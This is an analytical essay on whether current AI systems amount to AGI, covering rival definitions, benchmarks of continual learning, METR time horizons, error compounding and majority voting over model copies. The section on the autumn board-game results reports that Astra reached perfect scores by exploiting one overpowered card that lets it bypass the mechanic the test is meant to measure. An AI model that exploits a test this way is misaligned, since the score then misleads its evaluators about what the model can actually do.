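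The Charter's rule would give him the best chance of being right, but the published results don't show whether he is. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Neither benchmark measures what share of paid work Astra does better than people.

Huang had been clearer in March, when he also said that AGI had been achieved. Jacobs recounts in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. He answered that the company did not have to last. He imagined an AI agent creating something that became an instant hit and then faded, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building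 Nvidia at zero. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, since one brief success among many attempts would be enough and the failures would not matter. By that standard, a system could be AGI even if it could not learn from a customer.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, applies something close to the opposite rule. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The word "any" makes this a minimum rule over skills. The definition is also entirely about learning, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as one capability in ten. Astra had just come close to a perfect score in one of the two set-ups for the foundation's newest test, yet ARC Prize said that it was not claiming AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and goals and the real world does not. Under this definition,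 one skill that a system can't learn is enough to refute a claim of AGI, while no finite number of successes proves it.

Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied to Huang with a list of ten requirements, of which he thought Astra met one or two. If all ten are necessary, the list is another case of the minimum rule. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that the list comes from a bet and that several items look more like superintelligence. Marcus's claim that declaring victory without a definition only confuses matters is stronger.

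Forrester, a consultancy that sells advice on planning for AI, decided that AGI had arrived. It had set three criteria in August 2025: learning, collaborating, and building tools. It judges that Astra barely meets two of them and describes collaboration as the weak one. It reaches this conclusion partly because its standards are low. Its first stage of AGI only has to work within one domain under close supervision, and it gives Astra credit for learning even though what Astra learns disappears at the end of the session, which was Patel's complaint about language models. Forrester and Patel could therefore agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

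Some of those involved also have something to gain. Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus raised Huang's financial interest. That interest is a reason to ask for the definition, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### What the definition is for

The choice between requiring every capability and requiring most of them looks much less arbitrary when someone has a decision to make than when AGI is treated as a natural milestone that scientists are trying to locate.

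A contract needs a test that an auditor can check, which may be why profit once seemed an attractive test for AGI. Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Nobody has to choose a test for AGI if no payment depends on it. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

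An employer wants to predict how well a system will do a job. Researchers could find the right rule for this by giving systems with different capability profiles the same long jobs and seeing which way of combining the scores best predicts the results. If the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean, that would be evidence of a weak link. Fourati's comparison with two benchmarks is a first step, but a full test would need many systems and actual work. The best rule would probably differ between jobs, as it does between food safety and venture capital.

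As Jones argues, an AI's strongest capability can matter more for safety than its weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can engineer a pandemic or mount a major cyberattack, and say such AI could arrive before AGI. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk without ruling on whether it was AGI. The minimum rule is therefore the wrong test for when a government should take precautions.

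People who ask when AGI will arrive usually want to know when AI will be able to do what a capable person does over months of work. Some form of weak-link rule suits that question, and under any such rule GPT-5's result depends mostly on its score of zero for memory storage.

Whether GPT-5 deserves a zero for memory depends on what one tests. The sample questions require a system to recall the name of someone it met yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A model whose harness keeps good notes could answer many of them. Like Khoja and Hiscott, Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the gap, but an employer might give the notes some credit. On the figures in the table, raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 per cent would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

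## Can systems learn from experience without changing their weights?

An employer who accepts good notes as memory needs to know how well they work in practice. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify systems by whether they keep what they learn in the current input, which is lost when the session ends, in an outside store such as a memory file, or in their weights. Because deployed models have fixed weights, tests of them can cover only the input and the store. Such tests are the best available check on Amodei's view that models may not need to change their weights.

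The more careful tests of learning compare a system that has had practice with the same system starting fresh, because a strong model may score well on its first attempt without learning anything from practice.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six series of problems, in software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each series has a hidden regularity that a model could not have learned in training but could discover as it works. Two or three specialists reviewed each series to check that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

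In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

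The researchers run every system twice, once with its experience of the earlier problems and once with none. The difference in reward is the gain. Suppose that on a late question an agent with experience needs 3 queries and the same agent starting fresh needs 9. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, so the gain is 0.4. A better model that needs 3 queries either way has a reward of 0.8 and a gain of zero. To compare different series, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

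normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If the maximum is 1, the first agent's normalised gain is 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent.

The researchers compared plain in-context learning, which leaves the whole history in the input, with a notepad that the model rewrites and with two dedicated memory systems. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The researchers also ran the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise a conversation when it grows too long. The table shows the normalised gain, in per cent, for the three models tested with more than one method.

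| Model | Whole history in the input | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for Sonnet. With GPT-5.4, in-context learning earned more total reward than the memory systems but tied with Mem0 on gain. Gemini did slightly better with the notepad, though the margins of error overlap. With the whole history in its input, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent, less than the cheaper Sonnet.

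The series are also short, with tens of problems each, so the history mostly fits in the input, which favours the plain method. A record of six months' work would not fit. A gain of 25 per cent is measured against a theoretical maximum that probably no learner could reach, since the first question always comes before there is anything to learn from. It therefore doesn't mean a quarter of what a person would gain.

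Sonnet improved most at sales forecasting and at radio monitoring, which requires remembering which transmitters exist while some are silent. It gained almost nothing in disease forecasting, although the specialists had judged the pattern learnable, and the systems seemed to pick up misleading correlations. This broadly fits the distinction between learning a band's repertoire and learning the instrument, since success depends on good records in the radio series and on good inference in the disease series. The software series is an exception, because gains were small even though a codebase's layout is easy to write down. One possible reason is that an agent starting fresh can read the code again.

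The researchers also separated the gain on the first problem after a change, which depends on carrying over old knowledge, from the gain on later problems, which depends on adapting. Sonnet with a notepad carried over knowledge best, while Claude Code and systems given their full histories adapted faster. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback, as Claude did with its misplaced building in Pokémon.

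### When notes get in the way

Notes are still much better than nothing. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every form of memory beat having none for every model. Adding a specialised memory system to the harness's own notes helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

An extra note can do harm when it holds a lesson from one kind of work that may be wrong for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair in which the same families of problems kept coming back. When the agent could retrieve only lessons from the same family, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816, with the lessons unchanged. In a further 27 paired runs, memory sorted by family beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never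 updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no learning at all. Leaving the weights alone avoids catastrophic forgetting, but new notes can still interfere with old skills.

Sorting lessons by family works less well when a job needs lessons from several families at once. AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, covers this case. As *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, AgentCL arranges tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning into controlled sequences, and tests both memory and the ability to combine lessons from earlier tasks. The 2026 paper applies a similar idea to machine-learning research, where each task is a full cycle of forming hypotheses, running code and choosing a solution. It separately measures how earlier work changes the agent's starting point, exploration and final result. This helps distinguish the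 advantage of starting from earlier code from an improvement in the agent's research ability.

### Thirty rounds of a board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 1 July 2026) tests agents that can carry only lessons from one playthrough to the next. Models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The test covers only the first five days of the game's campaign, which take a person two to four hours and offer 21 objectives. The models have the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they can keep notes. They play 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of the playthroughs count.

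Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Newer models scored modestly better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Epoch saw no evidence that the ability to learn during play had improved.

The main reason is fatigue, a mechanic in which enemies and obstacles remove cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so the deck serves as the player's health, time and resources. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round. Even with practice, the models kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the threats around them.

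The models also explored little. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch counts 32 broad types of deck, but every model used its most-used type for at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through four practice games just to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing everything one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, and a later guide with step-by-step instructions added more. So the models can follow good notes better than they can write them. This is evidence against the idea that a harness can replace experience by itself, but an employer could still help the models if its staff are willing to write the guide.

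The expert figure in the July report came from one player's account of a recent near-perfect game, and Epoch's estimate that beginners would score between 0 and 8 was a guess. The report showed that the models didn't improve, but these figures could not show how fast people improve.

### A learning curve over 72 hours

Six days after Epoch's report, ByteDance Seed, a research group at the company that owns TikTok, published a much more hopeful result in *EdgeBench* (2026). The group gave five models 134 long tasks, including scientific analysis, software, office work, mathematical proofs and games. The models worked on each task for at least 12 hours, about 38,000 hours in all. They could test their work as they went and submit it to a judge, which returned scores or comments.

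Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far rose along a smooth curve:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢd/t)^β)

Here t is time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling, tₘᵢd is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time, and is called a log-sigmoid. It explained at least 99.7 per cent of the variation for every model, and also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours of a 12-hour run predicted the rest to within a point.

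The ByteDance researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small pieces of score, in which each piece the agent earns makes its neighbours easier to earn. For example, once a program can read its input file, the agent can fix the calculations that follow. Let x be the share of the attainable score the agent already has. If every earned piece helps every unearned piece about equally, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at the start, when few earned pieces can help, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near the end, when few pieces are left to earn.

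The explanation also needs a reason for the logarithm. The researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do, so that equal steps of progress take equal multiples of time. This gives

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x), and therefore x/(1 − x) = (t/tₘᵢd)^β

The ratio of points gained to points still available grows as a power of time. Opus 4.8 follows this pattern closely, averaging 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. With a ceiling of 55, which fits these scores, the ratios are 2.4, 4.9 and 9.6, so they roughly double each time the hours double. The same fit gives 51.4 points at 12 hours, and the actual score was 51.3.

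It also implies that Opus 4.8 would gain less than two more points in the next 12 hours. The ByteDance researchers caution that the ceiling describes the range they measured, not an absolute limit. But the curve nearly flattens within a day, while an employer hopes a worker will keep improving for six months.

The formula is also less certain than its fit suggests, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. The curve describes only averages, since single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps.

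*EdgeBench* claims that models' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures how much each model's score rose in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models started about equally low, averaging 6.9 points. The gain grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Later models didn't always submit more often, but more of their submissions improved the score. But the measure is narrow, and gains on a score capped at 100 can't keep doubling for long.

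### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the disagreement doesn't come from different models. It comes mostly from what counts as learning.

*EdgeBench* records an agent's best score so far, which can't fall and can rise by luck. An agent that learned nothing and scored at random between 0 and 10 on each attempt would have an average best score of 5 after one attempt and 9.1 after ten. To check for this, the ByteDance researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the best of the six scored 36.1, so experience added 6.9 points beyond luck.

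But the agent in the continuous run kept its files as well as its lessons. An agent that starts again has to rewrite its program, while one that continues can keep a working version and fix the remaining problems. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions, of which 27 noticeably raised its best score, each building on the one before. In Earthborne Rangers, only notes carry over from one game to the next. For the video editor's client, *EdgeBench* would be like 12 hours of work on a single episode with feedback on every cut, while Epoch's test would be like a series of new episodes, which is the situation Patel complains about.

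Agents in *EdgeBench* also often get feedback from the judge on where their work falls short, whereas the agent in Epoch's test has to find out which objectives count.

The derivation of the log-sigmoid assumes that any piece of progress helps with any other, and the ByteDance researchers say that the curve can fail where a task has a strong bottleneck. Fatigue is such a weak link in Earthborne Rangers. A player who can't control it loses half the rounds in each day, and learning more about the map or the objectives does little to get them back. An average over 134 varied tasks hides such bottlenecks, but a person's job may contain one.

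*EdgeBench* does support Amodei on one point. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. Both versions could save files, so long inputs evidently hold something that notes leave out.

### The same weights, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC-AGI tests, shows how much the software around a model can matter. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the system has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, so it measures how much experience the system uses to learn a game.

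In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. It scored 62.7 per cent with the common harness and 99.9 per cent with the other, the "Provider Adapter". According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the common harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to make. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the older part of long conversations with a summary.

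OpenAI had found the same effect on an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A gap of 37 points with identical weights means Astra had learned how to play but between moves was losing part of what it had learned. The common harness is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. The adapter is closer to how a person plays, because people don't have to rebuild their reasoning from notes before every move. A poor result in one harness sets only a lower limit on what a model can learn.

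But even the 99.9 per cent result covers only learning within a single game. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' terms, this learning resets at the end of a session. Astra now does it about as well as people do, at least in small worlds with stable rules, but the result is no evidence of what Astra would retain from one client or month to the next.

### The autumn results on the board game

Astra reached a perfect score on more than half its attempts at Epoch's board game by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the test's designers. Epoch banned the card on 22 September because it lets a player bypass fatigue and efficient travel, which the test is supposed to measure. The best human player had used the card too, and finding such a card is arguably what a good learner should do. Checks on several other models suggested that the ban hardly affects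 their scores.

Epoch AI's page for the test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, now has a better measure of learning. A model plays eight practice games and then two that count. Epoch takes the better of those two scores and subtracts the better of two scores from a run with no practice. Since both figures are the best of two, luck should largely cancel out. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

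The flat result from July no longer describes the newest models, which improved without any change to their weights. These gains should be interpreted with some caution, because the harness can affect scores as much as practice does. Changing only how long the conversation gets before the software compacts it moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Epoch stopped running 18-game versions because the extra games had little effect, which suggests that the learning levels off early.

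An outside audit by Generality Labs in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Generality Labs suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models do this by themselves, but it accepted that the test probably understates what they could learn with more help.

The human comparison no longer depends on one person. Epoch paid 15 people to play under similar conditions in July and August, and 13 finished. The best reached all 21 objectives, and Epoch says leading models' average performance is now above the median human's. That comparison measures final scores rather than learning. People's gains from practice are harder to measure because each person can play the game for the first time only once. Epoch subtracts a player's early scores from the later ones, which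 may overstate people's gains if they treat the early games as exploration.

### Five assignments in one job

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) more closely resembles ordinary employment. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments for the same role, and the agent has to pass one to reach the next. Later assignments build on earlier ones, for example by drawing on a client's preferences or a method that worked. The models' weights stay fixed, while the harness keeps its memories and skills.

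Claude Code with Opus 5, the best of 17 combinations, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. These results include one chance to revise after feedback, which typically added about five points.

The figures are low partly because one failure ends the task. A system with a constant 76 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 47 per cent of the total, almost the same share, and would complete about 30 tasks. Opus 5 did slightly worse than that on the later assignments. Either experience didn't help much or the later assignments are harder, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone. The designers let an agent start at any assignment with the files it needs, so researchers could compare agents that have the experience with agents that have only the files.

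### What would settle the question

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the evidence that a claim of continual learning needs. The gain from experience should last through a delay and unrelated work, the system should be able to revise what it learned when the world changes, and the lesson should apply to new cases. Continual Learning Bench covers revision best, through its renamed tables, and Epoch's game covers new attempts at the same task, but none of the tests lasts for months.

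A decisive experiment would give the same six-month job to three copies of one model and to a capable newcomer. One copy would start each assignment fresh, one would keep notes and past work in its harness, and one would do that and also update its weights after each assignment. The rules would change partway through, and researchers would grade only new assignments, so that nobody earned credit for reusing old files.

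If the copy with notes kept pace with the human newcomer, Amodei would be right about that kind of work, and a lack of continual learning in the strict sense would not be holding up AGI there. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the copy with changing weights kept improving, Patel would be right. If both copies levelled off while the newcomer kept improving, that would point to Sutskever's explanation, that models generalise poorly from experience wherever they store it.

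The copy with changing weights is the obstacle to running this comparison, because no company yet offers such a system. Asawa and colleagues did not test one, but they hope others will contribute some. The other two copies and the newcomer could start now. If the notes were enough to match the newcomer, the copy with changing weights would not be needed.

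## Do errors multiply over a long task?

A system that remembered everything from one assignment to the next could still fail at a six-month job, because a long job has many steps and may need all of them to be right. This applies Kremer's product within a single task. If an agent does each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. On this account reliability is the weak link, and a system could match people on every single step yet still be useless for a long project.

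### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun has long used this arithmetic against language models. They write one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it, which is why researchers call them autoregressive. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from his slides. If e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

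P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* copies posts in which LeCun says that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem, and that the remedy is a fluent model that is not autoregressive.

His slides state one assumption, that errors are independent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the argument also assumes that no error is recoverable, whether because nobody notices it or because nobody repairs it. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people run, many of which use a separate program to check the model's output.

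Both assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose the agent still errs on 1 per cent of steps on average, but it never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half. It then completes 57 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent, because the mistakes cluster, as in Kremer's faulty cars. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption (recounted in Sawtell-Rickson 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

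If the agent instead repairs nine mistakes in ten, it completes 100 steps 90 per cent of the time. At 1,000 steps its success rate is back to 37 per cent, so repairing a fixed share of mistakes only delays the collapse. But people also make mistakes at some steady rate, and they still finish buildings and tax returns. Either they repair nearly all the mistakes that matter, or most mistakes don't matter much. The formula assumes that neither is true of language models.

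Brown University (2026) reports that in an April talk LeCun still treated language models as essentially a dead end, though there he stressed their reliance on text. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's time horizons offer a way to check whether failures really build up at a steady rate. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, mostly by timing people. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The length is the person's working time, not the agent's. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

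chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a model in which an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. In this model, the 80 per cent horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long, since an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at one task length would succeed about 51 per cent of the time at three times that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable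 number instead of two.

Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the 99 per cent horizon would be a seventieth of the 50 per cent one. At METR's doubling time of seven months, agents would reach 99 per cent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50 per cent. He presented this as suggestive, and said that nobody knew whether it held for other kinds of work.

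The half-life model fits later AI models much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR, using its original set of tasks, estimated that model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
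|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged set | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 | 2 h 27 min |

METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, attributes the gap between the model's 50 and 80 per cent time horizons to a flatter success curve. If errors accumulated steadily, an agent with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes should complete 94 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 10 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Opus 4.5 managed 80 per cent of the 27-minute tasks, and METR's curve gives 33 per cent for the 16-hour ones. So Opus 4.5 fails short tasks more often than steady errors would predict, and long tasks less often.

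### What the flat curve means

One reading is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. The curve's shape parameter, κ, is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls over time. The estimated κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton compares this to whales, which have a thousand times as many cells as people and live longer but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because their bodies suppress errors better.

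This led Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He had expected Opus 4.5's wide gap to give it a κ closer to the human figure, and was still puzzled that it didn't.

The same curve can appear without any agent improving partway through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Within each group the failure rate is constant, and the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. Across all tasks, the 50 per cent horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Failures on short, hard tasks lower the 80 per cent horizon, while successes on long, easy tasks keep the overall success rate from falling as quickly at long durations.

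Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If a METR curve's 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even from tasks on which the agent gets worse as it goes. Opus 4.5's curve easily meets this condition, so Hamilton's result can't show that agents recover.

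Zhao looks instead at repeated runs of the same task. If an agent fails at a constant rate, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. If failures become more frequent as the task goes on, succeeding twice at the short task is easier. Zhao finds the second pattern for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the enlarged set, the result depends on whether METR timed people or estimated how long they would take. Zhao can't tell errors that build up during a task from difficulty that grows faster than the time people need. The analysis also rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that runs are independent.

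METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, those that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR starts six runs of each task. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on about 3 per cent of tasks, not two thirds. Whether GPT-5 succeeds evidently depends much more on which task it gets than on luck during the run. Its failures look more like the result of particular tasks needing something it can't do than of random slips adding up.

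Part of the gap is also an artefact of measurement. METR fits a curve on which agents almost never fail very short tasks. When they sometimes do, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved, and its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve, and the last row of the table shows the result of METR's rough correction for them. The corrected ratio is still only about half of what a constant error rate implies.

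METR gives other warnings about these numbers. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take a person 8 hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The choice of tasks alone often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

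The 99 per cent horizon, the figure an employer would most want, is unknown. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's half-life gives four minutes. Ord now calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and the seven-second figure probably means that the curve doesn't apply at 99 per cent.

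### Buying reliability with copies

Kremer assumed that quantity can't replace quality within one production line, but an agent's owner can run as many copies of it as she can pay for. Suppose three copies attempt each step independently, and the system takes the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy has an error rate of e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. An error rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 per cent to 97 per cent. With five copies, the system would complete 10,000 steps about 91 per cent of the time.

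The copies have to vote at every step. If three copies each carried out all 100 steps and the system compared only their final results, at least two would be right only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a single copy. Voting improves accuracy only when each copy is right more than half the time.

The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In "Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components" (1956), he studied how a machine or a brain could compute reliably with parts that sometimes fail. He proposed duplicating the signals and repeatedly restoring them by majority vote. He also accounted for failures in the parts that count the votes, which limit the method because the final result can't be more reliable than the last of those parts. This is a minor problem for language models because ordinary software counts the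 votes.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models working alone had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate fell to zero.

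Their system gives each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. For every move the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

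pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead on each move gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect million-move solution, and requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9 per cent chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little extra computation per step to stay reliable. If each copy handled several moves at once, the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per copy, because whole sequences would rarely match.

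The system also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. The error rate was near 10 per cent among answers longer than about 700 tokens, and discarding suspect answers greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The run finished without errors.

This result is a strong reply to LeCun's formula, since the million-step output was perfect even though the individual answers were autoregressive and fallible. It is weaker evidence about long jobs, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, and the current position contained everything each copy of the model needed to know. They say they tested how well the models execute a strategy, not whether they have the insight to find one.

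### Where voting fails

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that the agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, and that one in ten of those errors falls on a step that every copy gets wrong. Each step then has a 0.1 per cent chance of an error that voting cannot catch, so a 1,000-step task succeeds at most 37 per cent of the time. In the Hanoi experiment, however, two runs of the model on 10,000 random moves had no errors in common, although one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

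The overlap is much larger on METR's tasks. Zhao reports that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks, and three copies of it would all fail those too. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or mixing different models, which should help with occasional slips but not with something that no available model can do.

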